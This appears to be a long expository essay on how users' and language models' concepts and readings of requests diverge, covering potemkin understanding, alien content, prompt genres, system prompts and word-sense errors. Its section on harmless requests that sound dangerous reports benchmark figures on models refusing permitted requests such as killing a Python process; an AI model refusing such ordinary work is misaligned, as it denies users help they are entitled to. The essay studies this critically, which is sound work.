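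Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models, including several from 2026, to list whatever came to mind for abstract words, rather than to give ratings. A person thinking of "art" might list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert and creativity. In the main experiment, each model listed four properties for each of 293 nouns, and did this ten times. Another model then sorted the properties into four categories: sensation and movement, inner states and emotion, social matters, and verbal associations. For each category, the researchers calculated the correlation between models and people across all the nouns. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model used the category for the same nouns as people did, and 0 would mean no relationship.

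No model averaged more than about 0.38 across the four categories. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored about 0.26. The models listed too many verbal associations and too few feelings. They also resembled each other much more than they resembled people. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people than smaller ones. A second experiment with other words and categories gave almost the same maximum.

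The researchers estimated that two groups of people would reach about 0.97 on the main test. Using groups favors people a little, because averaging hides the individual differences that Marti and colleagues found. One person's list might match the human average much less closely. But averaging doesn't explain why the models all erred in the same direction. Changing the prompt's wording or the number of properties didn't close the gap either.

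When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate words directly, the best came within about 0.1 of the human level, and larger models did better. So the models have much of the information about how concepts relate to feeling and the senses, but they don't bring it up the way people do. A user who asks an open question may get an answer that leaves out what a person would mention first, even though the model would supply it if asked for it.

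Qiu (2025) reports that structured conceptual representations emerged from language prediction alone, matched human judgments and aligned closely with patterns of brain activity. These findings are more favourable to models but compatible with the earlier ones, since two systems could organise concepts in similar ways and still differ in what they say first about "art".

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

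All these tests measure what someone associates with a concept. For most users, it matters more whether a model applies the concept correctly. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests designed for people can be misleading about this.

Their argument starts from why exams work. Someone who wrongly thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong, and all their haiku will be wrong in the same way. Because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, a few well-chosen questions can rule out every common misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that sorts examples into valid and invalid, and write *f*\* for the correct one. A model has potemkin understanding, named after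 the sham villages of Russian legend, if

f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in the keystone S, but f ≠ f\*

If a model can correctly answer questions that would show understanding in a person and still have the concept wrong, a good exam result is much weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, treating a correct definition as evidence that a model understood the concept. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they misclassified just over 27% of examples, where guessing would get half wrong. (The published rate is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 represents guessing.) They also failed 40% of the time both when producing an example that met certain conditions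 and when editing one. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't.

In medicine, this kind of failure could be dangerous. A thunderclap headache is a severe headache that peaks within a minute and can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. A chatbot might define it correctly and still fail to recognise one when a user writes, "It came out of nowhere while I was washing up and it's the worst I've ever had." Its concept could have the same content as a doctor's, yet it would tell the user to rest instead of going to hospital.

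To test whether the models were at least consistent, Mancoridis and colleagues had them produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge it in a separate query. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, but the rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini, which was trained to reason before answering. GPT-4o's errors therefore can't all have come from a stable misconception, as the haiku writer's would.

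The study's weak point is its claim about people. The researchers gave examples of errors that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they didn't give people the same tasks and count their errors. Some of the tasks were hard. The psychology examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might struggle to say whether a particular post is an example of it. Writing a rhyme requires skill as well as understanding, and models process text as tokens instead of sounds.

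People can also be able to explain a concept but not apply it, or the reverse. *Avoiding Conflict* discusses the philosopher Diego Marconi's distinction between inferential competence, which is knowing how words relate to one another, and referential competence, which is being able to apply them to things. Some kinds of brain damage impair one and leave the other intact. Such cases are rare enough that examiners can usually ignore them, but Mancoridis and colleagues found a comparable split in every model they tested.

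The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current models make these errors. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how far academic tests trail the best available models, cautions that "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." A result for an old model may hold for a new one, but finding out requires rerunning the test. The argument about exams doesn't depend on the rates. Even if a new model got all 32 concepts right, a correct definition would be good evidence of understanding only if models that define a concept correctly also tend to apply it correctly.

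### Davidson's case against wholly different concepts

So far the model's concepts have been recognisably ours, with odd conceptions attached. A more radical possibility is that a model has concepts that no person has. In 1974, Davidson, whose account of malapropisms came up earlier, argued that a wholly different conceptual scheme makes no sense. His argument can be put in four steps:

1. Conceptual schemes go with languages, so a scheme wholly different from ours would belong to speakers whose language we couldn't translate at all.
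2. To count their sounds as a language, we would need reason to think that they use them to say things that are true or false.
3. We can explain what makes one of their sentences true only by stating the conditions in our own language, and doing so goes most of the way to translating it.
4. We could therefore never have good reason to say that something is a language and also that we can't translate any of it.

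Davidson made a separate argument about partial differences in concepts. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have two masts, and they differ mainly in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have misjudged its position, or may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. To decide between these explanations, we have to assume that most of the friend's other beliefs about boats are true. We can make sense of differences only against a background of agreement, and often nothing determines whether a difference lies in the concepts or in the beliefs.

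If Davidson is right, users needn't worry that a fluent model has a completely alien set of concepts. His argument is less reassuring about individual concepts, since a model could agree with us about nearly everything and still sort a few things in a way we can't match.

### Alien content

Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that AI systems could have alien content, meaning content that no human concept matches. In their example, people in a community are dying younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, traffic data and much else. The system identifies a crucial factor, which occurs in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor could be a new disease, which would only need a name. But it might fit none of our categories,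 such as "disease" or "violence", and then the researchers would struggle to work out what kind of thing they were looking for.

A follower of Davidson would say that we can always translate the system's output somehow. Cappelen and Dever give two replies. First, we might recognise that a system is sorting things intelligently and still find that none of our categories sorts them the same way. Second, Davidson's method of translation works by attributing beliefs and desires to a speaker, and an AI system might not have any, in which case we couldn't use the method.

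The reply about sorting is convincing for a case like the lifespan system, but it conflicts with little of what Davidson said. The researchers can recognise the sorting only because they and the system both pick out patients, birds and weather. Since they share these concepts, one untranslatable category makes the system's conceptual scheme only partly different from theirs.

If the system has no beliefs or desires, as the reply about beliefs assumes, it is less clear why its states count as content at all, and Davidson could say that it has no concepts, alien or otherwise. Cappelen and Dever (2025) repeat this reply in *Going Whole Hog*, whose main thesis is that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. If that thesis is right, systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, and the reply doesn't apply to the models that most people use.

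The book also offers possible evidence of alien content. In 2023, researchers had GPT-4 describe what activated hundreds of thousands of neurons, the small computing units inside an older model, GPT-2 XL. One neuron seemed to respond to expressions of certainty, such as "beyond a shadow of a doubt", but also to "police". For another, the best description was truth, skin or sun. Only a small fraction of the neurons got descriptions that captured much of their behaviour. Cappelen and Dever say this doesn't straightforwardly show alien content, and there are more ordinary explanations. A single neuron can take part in representing several human concepts, much as the letter "s" appears in many unrelated words. GPT-4 may also have been poor at writing descriptions.

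### Finding a near match, or learning a new word

Cappelen and Dever suggest two remedies for when translation fails. One is *bridging*, which means finding a content of ours that corresponds to the alien one without being the same. Our content may be similar to the alien one, or it may capture part of it, as a description of a painting captures some of what the painting shows. Sometimes the two contents correspond because they play similar roles. "Ouch" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it, so they don't mean the same, but a hearer who treats one as the other will usually respond sensibly.

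In the lifespan case, officials might describe the factor as "something like an infection that follows the weather". They could test this description by using it to predict which new cases the system will pick out. If most of the predictions are right, they can use the description to make plans, although it may fail where the factor is least like an infection.

*Integration* means acquiring the new concept. The researchers could introduce a word for it, say "gloobish", but Cappelen and Dever point out two ways to do this. If "gloobish" means "has whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes", the researchers have only a label, and they could talk about gloobish birds without learning anything about them. They want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, and to use the system only to fix which feature that is. People do this whenever they pick up a word from an expert. But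 deferring to an expert may involve respecting the expert's knowledge, which might make no sense with a machine, and nobody has shown that deference can pass meaning from a machine to a person.

Differences between human languages make integration somewhat plausible. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, *goluboy* and *siniy*, and an English speaker can learn to use them from examples. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tried something similar with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They extracted patterns from its internal states that seemed to be missing from human play, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then did better on further positions of the same kind. The evidence is weak because only four people took part, and chess experts have a great many shared concepts to build on. But it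 suggests that people can learn at least part of a machine's concept from examples before anyone has a good word for it.

### Xeno-representations

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, propose looking for alien concepts inside language models systematically. They write M for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately relate to human concepts. What remains is the set of xeno-representations:

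X = M \ H

They support the idea with an argument about infinite sets. A model's internal state at any moment is a list of numbers, and any set of such states counts as a possible property. If there are infinitely many possible states, a theorem by Georg Cantor shows that there are uncountably many properties, too many to put in a numbered list. Finite descriptions, whether in English, mathematics or computer code, can all go in such a list, so some properties have no such description.

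Real models are finite, so for them the argument is about the length of descriptions. A model with N possible states has 2^N properties. Even a toy network of ten units that are each on or off has 2^10 = 1,024 states and therefore 2^1,024 properties, a number with 309 digits. One could describe any of these properties by listing the states that have it, but for a real model the list might be far too long for anyone to write or read.

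The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't show that any model has a xeno-representation. The same argument applies to a mercury thermometer. If its readings form a continuous range, there are more sets of readings than descriptions, but that doesn't mean the thermometer has alien concepts. Nearly all the properties counted in the argument are arbitrary collections of states that the model never uses as a group. Pierucci and colleagues accept this. They require a representation to track some regularity reliably and to take part in the model's computation, and they say it is an empirical question which distinctions models use.

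To find out whether a model has concepts that people lack, researchers would look for an internal pattern that they can find repeatedly across many inputs, that changes the model's behaviour when they strengthen or suppress it, and that they cannot describe well or consistently. This reverses the usual order, in which researchers choose a concept such as refusal or deception and then look for it in the model. Those searches find mostly familiar concepts, which may reflect what is in the models or only what people looked for.

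The proposal sensibly separates identifying a pattern from understanding it, but it treats a pattern as alien when people fail to describe it. That failure may mean the pattern is beyond human concepts, or that nobody has found the right description yet. The paper gives no criterion for when a description is adequate. Its examples are also hypothetical. One, called an "Echoid", makes distant words more likely to share some feature of spelling. The researchers admit that people could describe this completely, so by their own definition it shouldn't count as alien. Naming such patterns helps researchers keep track of them, but a name of this kind is like "gloobish" used as a mere label.

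Xeno-representations are a reasonable hypothesis, but nobody has confirmed a case yet. If they exist, they might influence a model's answers without making those answers hard to interpret. Similarly, a patient can understand a doctor's diagnosis even though neither of them could describe the brain processes it depends on.

### How much has to match

*Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without conceptual agreement, and the evidence about finches and seals supports this. The woman with the headache needs "headache" to have the same content for her and the chatbot, and she needs the chatbot's conception of headaches to agree with a doctor's on the points that decide what she should do. The chatbot doesn't need to know what pain is like. It could also be wrong about the history of aspirin, or associate headaches with words where she associates them with a dark room, and still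 give her good advice. A disagreement about what counts as "sudden" could matter more than all of these differences.

How closely the user's and the model's concepts need to match therefore depends on what the user will do with the answer. If she wants a general explanation of headaches, a slightly odd emphasis does little harm, so the concepts can differ a good deal. But a user deciding whether to go to hospital needs the chatbot to classify her own headache correctly, and the potemkin results suggest that a good definition is poor evidence that it will. She would learn more by describing exactly how her headache began and asking whether it counts as a thunderclap headache, and why, than by asking what a thunderclap headache is.

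## Shared genres and the reading of a request

A user and a model can have the same concept of a burglary and still interpret a request to describe one differently. Suppose a trainee lawyer pastes a neighbour's statement into a chat: "I heard glass break at about two. When I looked over, the defendant was standing in the kitchen." Below it she types, "Describe how the defendant entered the house."

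If the user wants a summary for a court, the model should report that the neighbour heard glass break and then saw the defendant inside, and add that nobody saw him enter. The model should not infer that he broke a window. In a crime story, the model might have him put his elbow through the pane and tear his sleeve. If the user is writing a comprehension exercise for a school, the expected answer to how he got in is "by breaking a window", because pupils are supposed to draw the obvious inference.

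### Genre, topic and register

The three answers belong to different genres, which come with different expectations about how to take the words. In an essay from the early 1950s, the Russian literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin described speech genres as "relatively stable types" of utterance that develop in each area of human activity. They include greetings, military orders and novels. He thought hearers guess the genre from a speaker's first words and use it to predict roughly how long the speaker will go on and how the utterance will end.

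In *Genre Analysis* (1990), the linguist John Swales connected genres to discourse communities, which are groups that share goals and ways of communicating, and have members who know the conventions well. For Swales, texts belong to the same genre mainly because they share a purpose, which the community's experienced members recognise. Lawyers, for example, know that a case summary should let a judge see what the evidence supports. A language model is trained on texts from many such communities without having worked in any of them.

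Topic is what a text is about, and all three answers are about the same break-in. In everyday use, register is the level of formality. A summary can say "gained entry" or "got in" and still be a summary, and a novelist can tell a crime story in the stiff language of a police report. Linguists who follow Douglas Biber use "register" more broadly. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the variety of language that goes with a situation, including its purpose, audience, and whether people are speaking or writing.

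The three genres also have different domains. The court summary covers what the evidence shows about a real house, the story covers an imaginary house, and the exercise covers whatever the passage says, true or not.

### How a prompt signals its genre

Some phrases are strongly associated with one genre. Thellefsen and colleagues sort such cues by Peirce's types of sign. They point out that "In conclusion" belongs to the end of an argumentative essay and that "Act as a senior software developer" assigns the model a professional role. Examples can signal a genre without naming it. In one of their prompts, a user who wants academic French translates "The problem is complex" as "La problématique est complexe", using a more scholarly word than "problème". The model then has to continue in the same style.

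They also hold that tone affects the reply, and compare "Write a love letter to the moon" with "Summarize the gravitational effects of the moon on Earth's tides." But these prompts set different tasks, so a model could answer both correctly while ignoring tone. A better test would be to compare "So how did he get in?" with "State the means of entry," because they ask for the same thing in different tones.

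The trainee's prompt contains conflicting cues. "Defendant" suggests a legal context, but exam questions often begin with "Describe how". A model could interpret every word correctly and answer "He broke a window", which would be a good answer to a comprehension exercise. If the trainee copies it into her summary, she will present an inference as evidence. Adding "for the case summary" to the prompt would probably prevent this mistake.

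### Frames that the user cannot see

The company offering a service often establishes the context for a request before the user types anything. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) collected 1,309 system prompts and sorted their contents into seven topics, including the model's role, its communication style and safety. Of these prompts, 1,107 configured a model for one purpose, such as teaching German to beginners. Instructions about the model's role appeared in over 40% of the text segments in single-purpose prompts and over 25% of those in general-use prompts. A model set up to teach German might reasonably take the trainee's request as a sentence to translate.

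System prompts take precedence over what users write, and most platforms tell the model to keep its system prompt secret. When Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 users, 43% knew that system prompts existed, 45% suspected as much, and 12% had no idea. Since 44% of the participants used AI at least daily, awareness among the general public is probably lower. Companies can also change system prompts quickly. Neumann and colleagues found that the prompt for Anthropic's model Claude at first allowed some creative writing with sexual or violent themes, but within months ruled out graphic versions. A user whose story the model suddenly declined might blame the model or her own wording rather than the changed prompt.

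*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) gives an example of how much the setting can matter. Researchers asked models to score the reliability of a statement that contained contested claims about human populations. On the web, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs, on the grounds that a score would lend the statement scientific credibility. Through the API, the interface that programmers use, the same version gave a score of 25 every time. It may have treated the task as a public endorsement on the web and as a rating exercise through the API. However, GPT-5.1 Chat refused only through the API, in 6 of 20 runs in one round and 3 of 20 in the next, so the web isn't always the more cautious setting. The two interfaces may also differ in more than their system prompts.

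### A young genre

Prompts are themselves a young genre. *The Prompt as Practice* (2026), an essay in the *Electronic Book Review*, traces them to the classroom assignment and the command line. A teacher's prompt tells students what to write, often relying on conventions that beginners struggle to work out. On home computers of the late 1970s, such as the Apple II, the prompt was a symbol showing that the machine was ready for the user to type a command. With language models, "prompt" now means what the user types.

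People who write prompts borrow from both traditions. When an instruction is unclear, a command line normally returns an error message, while a student tries to guess what the teacher wants, as a model usually does. Some teachers leave assignments vague on purpose to avoid spoon-feeding their students, but the trainee has no such reason. Teachers also tend to know the answers to their questions and want to see the student's reasoning, whereas the trainee may just want to know what the statement says.

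Prompts are only partly a genre so far by Swales's standard. People who write them professionally exchange advice, and guides now recommend stating the context, specifying a format and giving examples. But most users have never read a guide and have little in common except the software.

### Fiction and hypotheticals

"The defendant came in through the kitchen window" can be true in the trainee's crime story and false of the real break-in. David Lewis, whose comparison of conversation with baseball came up earlier, suggested in 1978 that such sentences carry an unspoken "in the story". On a simplified version of his account:

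"In story S, p" is true if p holds in the worlds most like ours among those where someone tells S as known fact.

Readers assume that broken glass can cut a burglar in a story, even if the story never says so, because they use what they know about the real world to fill in what the author leaves out. A model therefore needs to know about both the real world and the fictional one to write the story well.

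Hypotheticals work similarly but usually change less. If the trainee writes "Suppose he had a key. Why would he break the window?", she changes one fact and keeps the rest of the case. When she then asks, "So what do we tell the judge?", the supposition is over, although she hasn't said so. A model that still treated the key as real would add invented evidence to her case.

Some statements in a story are also true in the real world. If a fictional burglar opens a lock by a method that really works, readers learn how to open a lock. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) mentions the worry that people could use creative writing as a pretence to get around a model's norms. So even when a model correctly recognises a request as fiction, it has a reason to consider what effects the text could have in the real world.

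### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

"How do I kill a Python process?" is a question about stopping a running program written in Python. A model that refuses because killing is wrong seems to have placed the question in the wrong domain. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) gives an example that fits this explanation. After ordinary training, a version of Llama 2 refused to answer the question, saying it could not help with "illegal or harmful activities". Another version, trained to state what a request is about before answering, identified it as a programming question and explained how to use the "kill" command.

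But a model can also recognise the domain and refuse anyway. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, 25 of which are explicitly set in a harmless context such as a sport, a video game or a film. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 24 of those 25 and partly refused the other. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it replied that it couldn't advise on this "whether in a video game or in real life", so it had evidently recognised that the question was about a game. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. When they removed the system prompt, the share of all 250 prompts that the model fully refused fell from 38% to 14%.

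GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the prompts overall, but it fully refused 52% of those asking for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

Those models are no longer current. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026 on XSTest and FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights, many of them from older generations, on the OR-Bench set. *RefusalBench* (2026) covers biology and includes 12 benign prompts, which each model received five times.

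| Harmless prompts | Models | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, 2023 | Llama 2 with original system prompt | 38% |
| XSTest, 2023 | GPT-4 | 6.4% |
| XSTest, 2026 | Six models from three companies | 0.4% to 2.8% |
| FalseReject, 2026 | The same six models | 15.2% to 45.2% |
| OR-Bench, 2026 | 21 open-weight models | 0.26% to 40.7% |
| Biology prompts, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.7% |
| Biology prompts, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% |

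Models have almost stopped refusing the XSTest prompts. This may be partly because the prompts have been public since 2023 and developers could train on them. The same six models still refused many prompts in FalseReject, which supports this explanation. The biology figures come from only 12 prompts, in a field where developers are deliberately cautious, so they are weak evidence about refusals in general.

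Developers may not need to accept these refusals in order to block dangerous requests. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03), though with only 21 models they could have missed a moderate relationship. But one small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, did well on both counts, refusing 0.8% of the harmless prompts and producing unsafe answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones. It must have used more than alarming vocabulary to tell them apart.

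The genre of a request can affect whether a model answers it, even when the task stays the same. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a test that presents logic puzzles in several wordings, Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles in formal wording, although these were no more dangerous than the versions told as stories. It answered 424 of the other 480 presentations, which included the stories.

Some refusals come from a separate filter that blocks the exchange, rather than from the model's own reading of the request. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly every question on RareBench, a medical test, while three other models refused none. On another medical test, 266 of its 305 refusals contained no text, which suggests that a filter stopped them before the model wrote anything. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning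 that the system had blocked, so the model had correctly read those questions as medical.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's report that Fable 5 rarely refused benign prompts about users' wellbeing, bias and other areas of its usage policy, since those prompts covered different subjects. Anthropic says the filters for the later Fable 5.1 produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but will still block some harmless uses. A user who gets a refusal usually can't tell whether the model misread her question, applied too broad a rule, or never received the question.

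### How models write in different genres

A model that recognises a genre may still write it oddly. For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) used 12,000 English texts, including academic articles, news, fiction and television scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of a text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with the human author's continuation. Their measures included 66 features of grammar and, less often, vocabulary.

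GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as people did, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", about twice as often. It used "tapestry" 155 times as often, in 23% of its outputs. Reinhart and colleagues note that such words may be unremarkable in fiction but stand out in academic or news writing. Versions of Llama 3 trained only to continue text came closer to human style than versions also trained to follow instructions. Instruction training therefore seems to make models' prose denser and heavier in nouns, whatever the genre.

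Continuing a text is easier than working out a style from a described situation. Nieth and colleagues tested the harder task with seven open models and five registers, including recorded conversation, news and the introductions of research papers. They measured the distance between human and model texts in each register, which in simplified form is:

distance = S_HH + S_MM − 2 × S_HM

S_HH is the average similarity of the human texts to each other, S_MM is the same for the model's texts, and S_HM is the average similarity between the two groups. The distance is close to zero if the groups use grammar and vocabulary in the same way. Two samples of human writing rarely differed by more than about 0.0025. Every model's distance from human writing was larger than this in every register, especially in conversation. Versions of Qwen came closest to human writing in conversation, stories and news,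 and Apertus 70B came closest in research papers and how-to articles. Giving the models up to three human examples usually helped only a little.

These studies measure style, so they don't show that models misidentify genres. A model can recognize that a request calls for a news report and still use too many participles in it. The prompts in Nieth and colleagues' experiment also contained strong hints about genre. The one for fiction was an instruction to write the opening of a story, so the model had little to infer. The models in both studies are older or smaller than the best current ones.

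Models' tendency to write formally can still change the genre of a user's own text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays people wrote with models contained half as many pronouns as essays they wrote alone, and that even minimal edits by a model removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns. Someone who asks for light corrections to a personal essay may get back one that reads more like an academic essay. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises an analysis of over 880,000 texts, which found that models made people's writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning.

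### Which norms apply

Genre also affects what counts as a good answer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel base this claim on the idea that conversation is a cooperative activity with a purpose. General rules, such as giving enough information and saying only what is true, apply to most conversations, but how to satisfy them depends on the purpose. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that we can't use a single standard to judge whether a model has spoken well, and they give examples from three domains.

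Scientists try to explain, predict or control things, so their claims need evidence and they should keep facts separate from opinions. In public debate, people with different beliefs have to live together, so civility matters too. When a citizen says what she needs, others judge her claim partly by her sincerity. In creative work, originality matters most, and a writer may break the rules that scientists follow. If a model said "I promise I'll be at the window at midnight", the promise would be empty in most conversations but acceptable when the model is playing a burglar.

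Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the three domains are simplifications. Norms vary within science, since a textbook can simplify in ways a research paper can't, and colleagues can share hunches that neither would publish. Many conversations also mix domains. Political satire is both creative and part of public debate, and it may make its point by being uncivil.

Whether a model can know which norms apply depends partly on the model and partly on what the user has told it. The recent XSTest results suggest that current models handle familiar cases well, but the *EnigmaForge* result suggests that they can still respond to the form of a request at the expense of its content. Even a perfect reader would have to guess which norms apply to the trainee's original prompt, because her purpose isn't in the context window.

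A sensible way to guess is to compare the harm each mistake could do. If she wanted a story and the model writes a cautious summary, she gets a dull paragraph and asks again. But a story written when she wanted a summary might lead her to give a judge an invented detail, such as a torn sleeve. The model could also begin with "Going only by the neighbour's statement", so that she knows how it read the request. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that models could supply context in this way, and doing so would partly meet Sterken and Kirkpatrick's demand that users be able to find out what a model is assuming.

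Mixed genres are harder, even when the user names them. Suppose the trainee asks for an opening speech for a mock trial, a practice exercise that applies real law to an invented burglary. The speech should be as persuasive as one in a real court, but the rules usually forbid adding facts to the case file. A model that treats the task as fiction may invent a second witness, and one that treats it as a real case may warn her to consult a lawyer. The model has to take its facts from the fictional case file and its standards of argument from real courts, and the words "mock trial" are the only sign of this in her prompt.

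## Terms that user and model understand differently

A model can recognise the kind of text a user wants and still give a word in her request a meaning she didn't intend. Peirce called a sign that gets its meaning from convention a symbol, and Thellefsen and colleagues describe symbols as relying on "a shared system of meaning". Most words are symbols, but their conventions vary between trades, places and years. Models are trained on text that follows many of these conventions, so a model may have learned the user's convention but still apply another.

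### Five causes of mismatch

Suppose members of a gardening society try a new compost on half of their tomato plants. The society's secretary uploads the crop weights to a model and asks, "Did the compost make a significant difference?" The model runs a statistical test and answers that the difference was significant. In statistics, this means roughly that so large a difference would rarely occur by chance if the compost had no effect. Even a very small difference can be significant in this sense, and the treated plants produced only 1% more. The secretary takes "significant" to mean large, as most people outside statistics would, and orders two tonnes of compost. She doesn't notice the misunderstanding because the answer repeats her own word. She would have noticed it if the model had added "about 1% more".

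Suppose a user tells a model that her tomatoes have blight and asks what to do. She calls any dark patch on a tomato "blight", but to a plant pathologist late blight is a particular disease, and the model sensibly advises her to pull up the plants and destroy them. Her tomatoes actually have blossom end rot, which causes dark patches on the underside of the fruit and usually comes from uneven watering. She had never heard that term, so she couldn't have used it. A plain description, such as "sunken patches on the bottom of the fruit, leaves fine", would have helped more than the wrong name. She may never discover the mistake, because following the advice destroys the evidence.

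An ordinary word that the society uses with a private meaning is riskier than an unfamiliar word, because the model has already learned another meaning for it. Members call a plot that two people share a "double". When the secretary asks for the total rent on six doubles at £30 a plot, the model treats each double as twice the usual size and answers £360, although the society is owed £180. The arithmetic looks fine, so only someone who remembers last year's total is likely to object. If members had called shared plots "wendles", the model would have been more likely to reply with a question about what the word meant.

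Meanings can also change after a model's training ends. Suppose that in October the council starts to call a plot "dormant" if nobody has worked it for 60 days, and lets the society take such plots back. In December, the secretary tells the model that nobody has been to plot 9 since September and asks whether it is dormant. The model says yes because little grows in winter, so its answer is right under the new rule only by luck. If she then asks whether the plot is still dormant now that the tenant has planted garlic, the model may say yes again, and she may take back a plot that somebody is using.

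The last cause is that a word can mean different things in different countries. When the secretary asks for a motion "to table the fence proposal", she wants the meeting to discuss it, as the term means in Britain. In the United States, it means postponing the discussion. She would notice the mistake at once if the model drafted "This meeting agrees to set the fence proposal aside". A draft that repeated "table" would hide the mistake, but would do no harm if everyone at the meeting was British. The misunderstanding matters more when a model acts on the word. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone asking a shopping agent to buy "red pants size medium". A British user would mean underwear, but a model that assumes American English would order trousers, and the user might not find out until the parcel arrived.

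### How the surrounding words select a sense

As the example of "racket" showed, a model uses the surrounding text to determine which sense of a word is meant. If that text has few clues, the model tends to default to the sense that was most common in training.

In *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026) tested whether models distinguish the senses of "may" and "must". "Alex must be at school" can mean that Alex has a duty to be there, or that he is probably there because his bed is empty. In mostly written American English, about 84% of uses of "must" concern duties and the like, while about 83% of uses of "may" concern what is likely or known. The researchers averaged a model's internal representations of each word in each sense, then checked which average a new example was closer to.

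On isolated sentences from parliamentary debates and film subtitles, GPT-2 was right 99% of the time for the more common sense of both "may" and "must". For the rarer senses, it was right 26% of the time for "may" and 8% for "must". On a different set of sentences, each preceded by a sentence written to make the meaning clear, it was right at least 95% of the time for every sense.

GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its representation of "must" in an isolated sentence did not reflect the words after it. RoBERTa, which uses the words on both sides, got at least 87% right on the same sentences. This suggests that GPT-2's problem was mainly a lack of clues. One exception to the pattern was that GPT-2 did badly on the more common sense of "may" in a small set of remarks that mothers and children made while playing. The largest model in the study had 6.9 billion parameters, so the figures are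 weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes, but they illustrate the mechanism well.

Suppose a neighbour promises a society a strip of land and then changes his mind. The society's secretary asks a model, "A letter says our society gave no consideration. How should we reply?" In everyday English, this means the society was thoughtless. In contract law, consideration is what one side gives in return for the other side's promise, and English courts generally won't enforce a promise without it unless the promise is in a deed. If we assume, for illustration, that the everyday sense has a probability of 90% in a sentence like hers and the legal sense 10%, the model will probably draft an apology.

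Now suppose she writes "A letter from a solicitor" instead. Let that phrase appear in 30% of passages that use the legal sense and 0.5% of those that use the everyday sense. Bayes' rule gives:

P(legal | phrase) = (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.005) = 0.0300 / 0.0345 ≈ 0.87

Three words have raised the probability of the legal reading from 10% to 87%. Learning to predict text should lead a model to respond to such clues in a broadly similar way, though it doesn't explicitly calculate these percentages. It also usually keeps to one reading throughout its answer. With 13% left for the other reading, it would therefore occasionally write a confident apology, and most users would see no sign of doubt.

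Current models are good at choosing a word's sense when they have a full sentence and a list of options. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on picking the meaning of words in context from a dictionary's list of senses. The best models scored about 95%, and some of the remaining errors involved distinctions so fine that professional lexicographers disagreed about them too. But a prompt doesn't come with a list of senses, and the paper describes its results as an upper limit on what models can do without one.

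A high average score can also hide errors on rare word senses. *BALANCER* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough, 2026) reports that models still struggle with these senses, and that misreading them can cause substantial errors later, especially in specialist contexts. The paper's system looks up outside information and makes the model consider every possible sense before choosing one. It achieved the best results yet on two tests of rare and difficult senses, so at least some of the errors come from settling on the usual sense too early.

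### Specialist, regional and new words

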